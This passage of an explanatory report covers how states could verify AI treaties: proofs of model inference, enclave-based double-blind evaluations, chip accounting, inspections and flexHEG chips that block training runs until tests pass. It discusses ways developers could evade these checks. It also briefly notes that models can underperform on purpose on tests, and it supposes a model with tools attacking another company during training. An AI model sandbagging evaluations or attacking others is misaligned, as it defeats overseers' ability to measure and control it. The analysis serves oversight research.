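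B can check a proof in seconds or less, but A needs far longer to produce it. Xia and colleagues collected these published results, which were measured on different computers and so are not directly comparable.

| System | What it proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes |
| DeepProve | Text written by GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights | One minute for 174 tokens |
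| VeriLoRA | One step of limited retraining, on models with 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |

In November 2025, such proofs still looked impractical for everyday use. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, because it would have to prove a new pass for every token. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once, and the underlying calculations have also become faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that the FlashProve system needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight the model uses, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM.

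At FlashProve's speed, one AI chip could prove a million tokens of Heron's answers, enough for 1,000 short tasks, in about 16 hours if Heron used 100 billion weights for each token. If each of those tasks instead needed a million tokens of reasoning and tool use, the proof would take one chip about 650 days, or 650 chips about a day. Long tasks would probably take even more time, because FlashProve's figure is for passages of only 1,024 tokens. A state could afford the computing, so the larger obstacle may be turning research software into something that both governments trust.

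These proofs also protect only A's secrets. A has to see B's questions to run Heron on them, so B can use each secret question only once. B may still learn some things about the model from a "zero-knowledge" proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists what its proofs of a commercial service may reveal, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers, upper bounds on its size and when the developer updates it. A would have to decide whether it could accept these disclosures.

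### What organisations have demonstrated

Researchers have tried steps 3 to 5 on a small scale.

| Year | Model | Test | Equipment | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-2, standing in for Anthropic's models | Five rows of a biology dataset | H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | Nobody had real secrets at stake |
| 2025 | A compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Amazon enclaves without AI chips | The tested model was weaker than the original |
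| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute | H100 enclave on Google's cloud | The participants were cooperating organisations |

Because the 2025 prototype had limited memory, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress the model, which contributed to a score of 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version. By submitting a compressed model, A could more easily pass a test of dangerous knowledge, so B would need proof that the tested model was as capable as the one in use.

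The 2026 pilot was the first of these to protect both a company's secret model and another organisation's secret questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses.

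However, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators had to trust that Google and the chip makers would not work together to expose the questions. Flash Lite is also one of Google's smaller models, so the pilot doesn't show that the method works for a frontier model spread over many chips. Singapore's prompts tested whether the model would produce harmful content, which is much easier to test with a list of questions than autonomous cyberattacks are.

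### Step 6: Check that A is using the model it tested

A could test Heron and then give its scientists a different model. One remedy is to run Heron in enclaves all the time. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, every answer comes with a signed record linking the answer to the tested model and that model's score.

Another method is to repeat some of the work. A records each request and answer, and B reruns a random sample on trusted equipment. But AI chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so A could blame a mismatch on rounding. An earlier way of making the results identical reduced the amount of work the chips could do by about 20%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes reporting extra information with each answer, so that a checker can reproduce the answer exactly without this loss.

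A faster method uses the fact that models that give sufficiently different answers also differ in their internal activity. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses this to produce proofs in milliseconds instead of minutes. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because it depends partly on statistical patterns in how models behave.

B needs about 300 random checks to be 95% sure of catching A if A sends 1% of requests to an untested model, and about 30,000 if A sends one in 10,000, by the same arithmetic as for clean test records. If Heron needed safeguards to pass, B also has to check those. Scher and Thiergart think it may be difficult to prove that a rival's filters are running properly.

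The remaining doubt concerns requests that A never recorded. These could run on computers that B doesn't know about.

### Step 7: Account for A's other large computers

Inspectors can count the AI chips in each of a state's declared data centres and compare the total with manufacturers' sales records. They can then ask the state to explain how it used the chips' computing time.

Suppose A declares 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and B can verify 95% of those chip-hours. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the unverified 5% is enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in 2025. To rule out a run above that limit, B would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours.

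Network monitoring can help, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange a lot of data. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of perhaps 128 chips that could communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still be used to answer questions, since sending text requires little data, but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a group of computers, so that B could later compare the hashes with A's account of the work.

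Electrical measurements may also reveal what a chip is doing without exposing the data it handles. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200. A result from one chip does not show that the method would work on a data centre whose owner is trying to disguise its workloads.

Neither method helps with a data centre that B doesn't know exists. To find one, B needs intelligence agencies or people inside A's project. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, note that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme and that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think states could set one up in less than a year. But whistleblowers would need a safe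 way to report and probably a promise of asylum, and a lack of reports would not prove that A had no secret project.

### Using inspectors instead of new technology

Inspectors can do some of what secure chips do. If B doesn't trust an attestation, its experts could watch A load Heron and run the test. They could also search the room for hidden connections and seal the equipment afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, states could start inspecting data centres almost immediately.

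Physical access also allows simple checks on the equipment. Suppose A supplies 20 supposedly identical machines. B picks one at random to run the test and takes the other 19 apart. If A has secretly altered one machine, there is a 95% chance that B will examine it. Altering more machines would make discovery more likely. This assumes that B's experts can recognise an altered machine. A would probably want to destroy the test machine afterwards because it had held the weights.

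States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START I nuclear treaty let American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors stay at some of each other's facilities around the clock. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice. But governments can stop cooperating, as Russia did when it stopped New START inspections in 2022.

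Inspectors who can read A's code could also steal its secrets, so technology that let B learn the same thing with less access would still be useful.

### Tests that don't fit in an enclave

A signed result can be authentic even if the test was poor. Scher and Thiergart regard secure testing as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, but think learning to measure danger will take long scientific work. In its 2026 summary, MIRI says AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

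Confidentiality can make testing harder. An enclave works best with a fixed list of questions, but a model's most dangerous abilities may appear only when testers retrain it, study its internal activity or give it tools, as OpenAI did in its hacking tests of GPT-6 Astra. Allowing such access inside an enclave would create more ways for the model and the questions to leak.

Some of these checks may be possible without revealing the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that provides secure enclaves, reports that the think tank Pour Demain used them to examine models' internal activity, with an overhead of 33–38%. For more flexible tests, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors work in a data centre that both states trust. The inspectors could then change the test when they noticed something unexpected, without asking both governments to approve every new program.

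### Three studies of what is feasible

Scher and Thiergart examine three goals: finding AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and proving that an evaluation is authentic. For the third goal, they want evidence that testers used the right model, protected both sides' secrets and measured what they meant to measure.

In 2024, researchers estimated that a method of proving that a state had deployed the same model it had tested was one to four years away. It might take longer if current chips had security flaws that nobody could repair. The researchers also thought it might be impossible to prove that testers had brought out everything a sufficiently advanced model could do.

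Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask how one state (B) could check that another (A) is following rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. B would have to establish whether A trained and used its declared models as it claimed, whether those models pass the agreed tests, whether A has accounted for all the work in its known data centres, and whether it has any hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence.

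| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record what they run | Most detailed evidence | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices examine data passing between chips | Technicians can add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
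| Sensors | Devices measure power use or other physical signs, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Technicians can add them to existing chips | Researchers still have technical problems to solve |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Fairly simple and almost ready | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Fairly simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
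| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | May not need A's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Each complete layer should be able to detect violations by itself, and several together should make up for each other's weaknesses. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, some layers might fail together. A small group of loyal scientists could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and an error in the trusted computers could affect the analysis of both network data and sensor readings.

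Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified. But they think states could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately make the problem hard. They assume that:

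- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
- better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of computing can do
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work
- treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

Harack and colleagues still conclude that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years. Their scheme would put special verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that could analyse sensitive information without revealing it to either state. But they expect rules for AI weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

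The three studies largely agree that inspectors and informants could provide some evidence now, and that a confidential technical system would take years to build. They differ more in scope. Baker and colleagues set aside small projects, while Harack and colleagues assume that small data centres could contribute to a dangerous project. A small hidden project could therefore break the rules in the Harack study while satisfying those in the Baker study.

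The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people worked on more than one of them. Scher and Miles Brundage both co-authored the Oxford report, and Brundage also worked with Baker. The 2026 pilot provides separate evidence that secure hardware can handle a confidential evaluation, but only between organisations that wanted it to succeed. To test the estimate of a few years, governments would have to fund a larger trial in which skilled teams tried to fake the results and steal the secrets.

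## Could the chips themselves refuse to run an unchecked model?

A developer without a licence can still train a model and face the penalty later. Chips that halted a training run until the model passed its tests would make evasion much harder. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a design for such chips, which Petrie and colleagues set out in April 2025. They call the system flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs.

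### The parts of a flexHEG

Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would have an extra component called a guarantee processor. It would sit between the chip and the rest of the data centre and could read the data and instructions passing in both directions. In the strongest version, everything would have to go through it, so it could also hold data back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests building it into the network card that connects the chip to other machines, because a different manufacturer could supply that card.

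The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip. For example, it would need roughly 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to double-check the work of one of that chip's 192 processing units. A simple processor is also easier to audit, and its designers could publish the plans without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

The rules are software that runs on the guarantee processor. A simple rule might block any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, while a more complex one might let the run continue if the model passes a test.

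A sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys the device uses to sign records. The circuit can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

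Finally, the rules expire, perhaps every three months. The owner must then install an update signed by the authorised parties, or the chip stops working. This lets the parties fix mistakes and add new rules, but it gives them great power over the chips' owners.

### One training run

Suppose a developer plans to train a hypothetical model, Heron, on 50,000 of these chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run would use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and take about 116 days. The rules require a test at 10²⁶ FLOP.

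1. At the start, the guarantee processors confirm that their rules are current. Heron's weights are random numbers, and the count of computation is zero.
2. Whenever a chip passes on an intermediate result, its guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for the computation that went into it. The next processor adds its own chip's work. The receipts record where each contribution came from, so the processors don't count it twice.
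3. On day 58, the count reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. The processors block any further training of Heron.
4. The developer loads the agreed evaluation and runs the unfinished model on it. A guarantee processor signs the result, along with a fingerprint of the weights.
5. If Heron passes, training continues until the next required test. If it fails, the processors go on blocking the run.

The developer might try to finish the job on ordinary chips. To prevent this, the guarantee processors encrypt the weights before the weights leave the enclosure, so only other approved devices can read them. The developer would have to start again elsewhere or defeat the hardware.

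A threshold like this does not prevent harm before day 58. If Heron had tools during training and attacked another company on day 40, the chips would keep running. The developer would still need the containment and monitoring that OpenAI tightened after the breaches of 2026.

### Can a chip recognise danger?

A guarantee processor can count operations much more easily than it can judge safety, but developers could still get around a limit on operations. A developer could do useful computation in advance on unmonitored chips and bring in the results as "training data", though Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable. It could also train several models, each below the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect smaller parts to perform worse, so regulators could compensate with a lower limit. Regulators could also ask developers to report their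 training runs, then look for suspicious groups of similar ones.

An automatic evaluation comes closer to measuring danger, but it has all the weaknesses of other tests, including that models can underperform on purpose. A chip also can't detect why someone wants an answer. It would run the same computation for a company looking for flaws in hospital software to repair them as for a criminal looking for a way to break in.

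These problems led Petrie and colleagues to retreat from the original idea of their co-author David Dalrymple. He imagined chips that would enforce the rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned them or what they were doing. The team concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions, and that authorities would need some information about what the chips are doing, a register of chips and occasional physical inspections.

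One solution is for the chips to halt Heron at 10²⁶ FLOP until they receive a signed approval for that run. Human testers would judge whether the model was safe, and the guarantee processors would only have to check the signature. If testing took six weeks, the delay would idle 50 million chip-hours, worth about $100 million at an illustrative $2 an hour, unless the developer had other permitted work for the chips. This approach wouldn't require a theory of which computations are dangerous, but it would depend on the testers' skill and the honesty of whoever holds the signing key.

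### Simpler controls

Other proposals require less of the hardware. A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, describes chips that need a licence to operate and chips that can't join large clusters. Another proposal is to check where a chip is.

| Control | How it works | What it helps prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A trusted computer times the chip's reply to a message | Smuggling | Dangerous training at an approved site |
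| Renewable licence | The chip stops when its signed licence expires | Long use by a smuggler or a banned company | Dangerous training by a licence holder |
| Networking limit | The chip can exchange data quickly with only a small group of others | Large training runs | Use or retraining of a dangerous model that already exists |
| FlexHEG | A guarantee processor applies rules to the work itself | Training past a threshold without a test | Dangers that the rules and tests cannot detect |

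Location verification relies on the speed of light. If a chip replies to a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The main way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device close to the trusted computer, so even this simple check needs some protection against tampering.

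If a chip needs a current licence to run, an authority can shut it off by refusing the next renewal. The authority can't rely on sending a "stop" signal, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. A smuggled chip with a 30-day licence would run for at most 30 more days, provided the authority knew it was missing.

The networking limit is the most direct obstacle to a frontier training run. At the speed assumed for Heron, an isolated group of 128 chips would need about 60 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. But it would need less than eight months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

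### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring a weak form of chip security through the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China rather than to block unchecked models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

Accounts differ on what that version would require. A House select committee described location verification as a requirement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but ZDNet Korea reported that the bill mandated neither location tracking nor a remote off switch. The text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) supports ZDNet Korea's account, because it would let the Commerce Department choose among several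 mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that buyers could move chips before an audit unless inspectors came at random or with very little notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company, a member of the association, could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

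By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, with minimal changes, to the annual defence package, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

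That version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not reach a developer using chips in Texas. It doesn't require safety tests either, so a foreign developer at an approved site could train an unchecked model. It is relevant to flexHEGs mainly because of the market it could create. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to increase demand for chips that can prove their identity and location, and manufacturers could build on those features.

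### Should the hardware verify or enforce?

States could use flexHEGs without letting them block anything. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements in which the chips only produce evidence with agreements in which they also enforce shared rules.

| | Hardware that verifies | Hardware that enforces |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if a state breaks the rules | Other states see that the evidence is missing or bad, and retaliate | The chips block the forbidden work |
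| Main gain | It is easier to build, and gives nobody new power to switch off chips | It binds states that change their minds, and still works on stolen chips |
| Main risk | Once the agreement fails, every state can race at full speed immediately | A state that secretly defeats the controls gains a lead while its rivals' chips still obey them |

Verification depends on retaliation, so it works poorly against terrorists or a government willing to accept sanctions. A government could also move chips to a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing. Enforcement handles both cases better because the chips would still block forbidden work.

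Yet Aarne and Petrie think that verification would probably make a treaty between two great powers more stable. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning a race is worth *W*. *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Neither state gains by cheating as long as

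W × (1 − d) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should keep the agreement unless cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. Under verification, the rival can respond as soon as it notices the cheating, which might keep the cheater's chance of winning close to 50%. Under enforcement, the rival first has to free its chips from the rules. If that delay raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, more than keeping the agreement.

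The result is sensitive to the values in the model. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit on *w* falls from 74% to 56%. Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe may also make agreements look more stable than they are. If losing the race were worth 0.3, a 68% chance of winning would be enough to tempt a state. Aarne and Petrie also identify a case that favours enforcement, in which a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules and evidence of cheating would arrive too late for its rival to respond. They did not find this plausible in 2025.

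As a compromise between the two, a state could lock its own chips to a rule for, say, six months, in a way that it could not undo and others could verify. Two rivals could take turns locking a few chips at a time, so that neither had to commit everything first. Each would also have to renew its commitment early, so that if one planned to leave, the other would have some warning.

### Who signs the rule updates?

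Someone has to approve changes to the rules an agreement enforces. Aarne and Petrie start with a small set of approvers, probably major powers or groups of countries, all of whom must sign each update. This would prevent one country from adding a rule that crippled another's chips. But it would also let the approver least worried about AI veto every new restriction, even when there was strong evidence of danger.

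A veto becomes more dangerous when rules expire. Suppose the United States, China and a group of other countries must all approve each update to the rules, and every chip locks if they can't agree on one within three months. A state that had secretly disabled the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. Each choice of fraction creates a different problem:

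- If one approver can grant an extension, it could sign a stricter update in public while secretly extending the old, looser rules for its own data centres.
- If two of the three have to agree, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave in to their demands.

Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, which would expose a secret extension unless a state claimed the chips were lost. The signing devices might also number each update and refuse to sign two that conflict. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to further research.

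They also suggest a permanent set of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips whose rules had expired could still work in small groups or run models that the approvers had declared safe. This would protect ordinary users if negotiations failed, but the designers would have to get it right the first time, because owners could not be forced to install a correction. Permanent permissions are probably too difficult for early versions.

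Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system for controlling computation could invite serious abuse. They reply that governments would adopt it only if they considered AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, in which case they would impose some control anyway. Shared control might be better than control by one government. That is a reasonable argument for requiring multiple signatures, but the signatures offer little protection if the approvers all want to suppress the same thing.

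### Trusting the factories

A rival state would also have to believe that nobody had hidden a flaw in the hardware, and publishing the design cannot guarantee that. Aarne and Petrie cite speculation that the American NSA deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the system together and justify every choice, or that each side supply its own guarantee processor for every device. Both processors would then have to agree before the chip could continue. Using two might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%.

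Inspectors could watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, assuming their tests could recognise it. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. Sampling therefore protects much better against secret training runs, which need many compromised chips, than against theft of a finished model's weights, which might need only one.

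The enclosure may be the hardest part to trust. Companies have sold tamper-resistant devices for decades, and *Technical Options* lists four current products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under an American security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them by April 2025, though someone had broken an older IBM device. It's unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a government, and enclosures for AI chips would also need to carry away much more heat.

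### False alarms, cost and delay

False alarms matter more when the hardware can destroy itself. If the sensors on each chip misfired once in 1,000 years, a data centre with 50,000 chips would lose about 50 a year. At roughly $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025, that would cost about $1.6 million a year, or 0.1% of the chips' value. A mistake in the rules could be far more expensive, because it might halt all 50,000 chips at once. *Technical Options* sets a design goal of keeping false alarms rare but gives no measured rate.

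There is no firm estimate of the system's cost either. As a rough guess, *Technical Options* suggests that developers might tolerate data-centre costs rising by 1–2% normally, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% if leaders strongly supported the idea. These figures describe what developers might accept, and the real cost could be higher.

The chips already in use are a more immediate problem. *Technical Options* estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7–3.9 years, or longer if the growth in computing power slowed. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones for frontier training sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. By then, better algorithms might let developers build dangerous models with far fewer chips.

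Options that could be introduced sooner are less secure. A new network card might work with existing chips, but an attacker could disconnect it more easily than a processor built into the chip. A change to the firmware, the chip's built-in control software, could make the chip require a renewable licence without any new hardware. Attackers can sometimes defeat such software by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks a signature. Governments could also recall some existing chips for modification, though not any that a state had hidden.

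Progress on the hardware was modest in 2025. *Technical Options* mentions a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail, which is much simpler than a processor that can inspect and block data.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, although early versions may be less secure and support only simple rules. They suggest that states could use the first few devices to test finished models under conditions both sides trusted, rather than to control every training run. The devices could not stop anyone from building a dangerous model, but they would show whether the hardware could survive a determined attack before governments relied on it for more.
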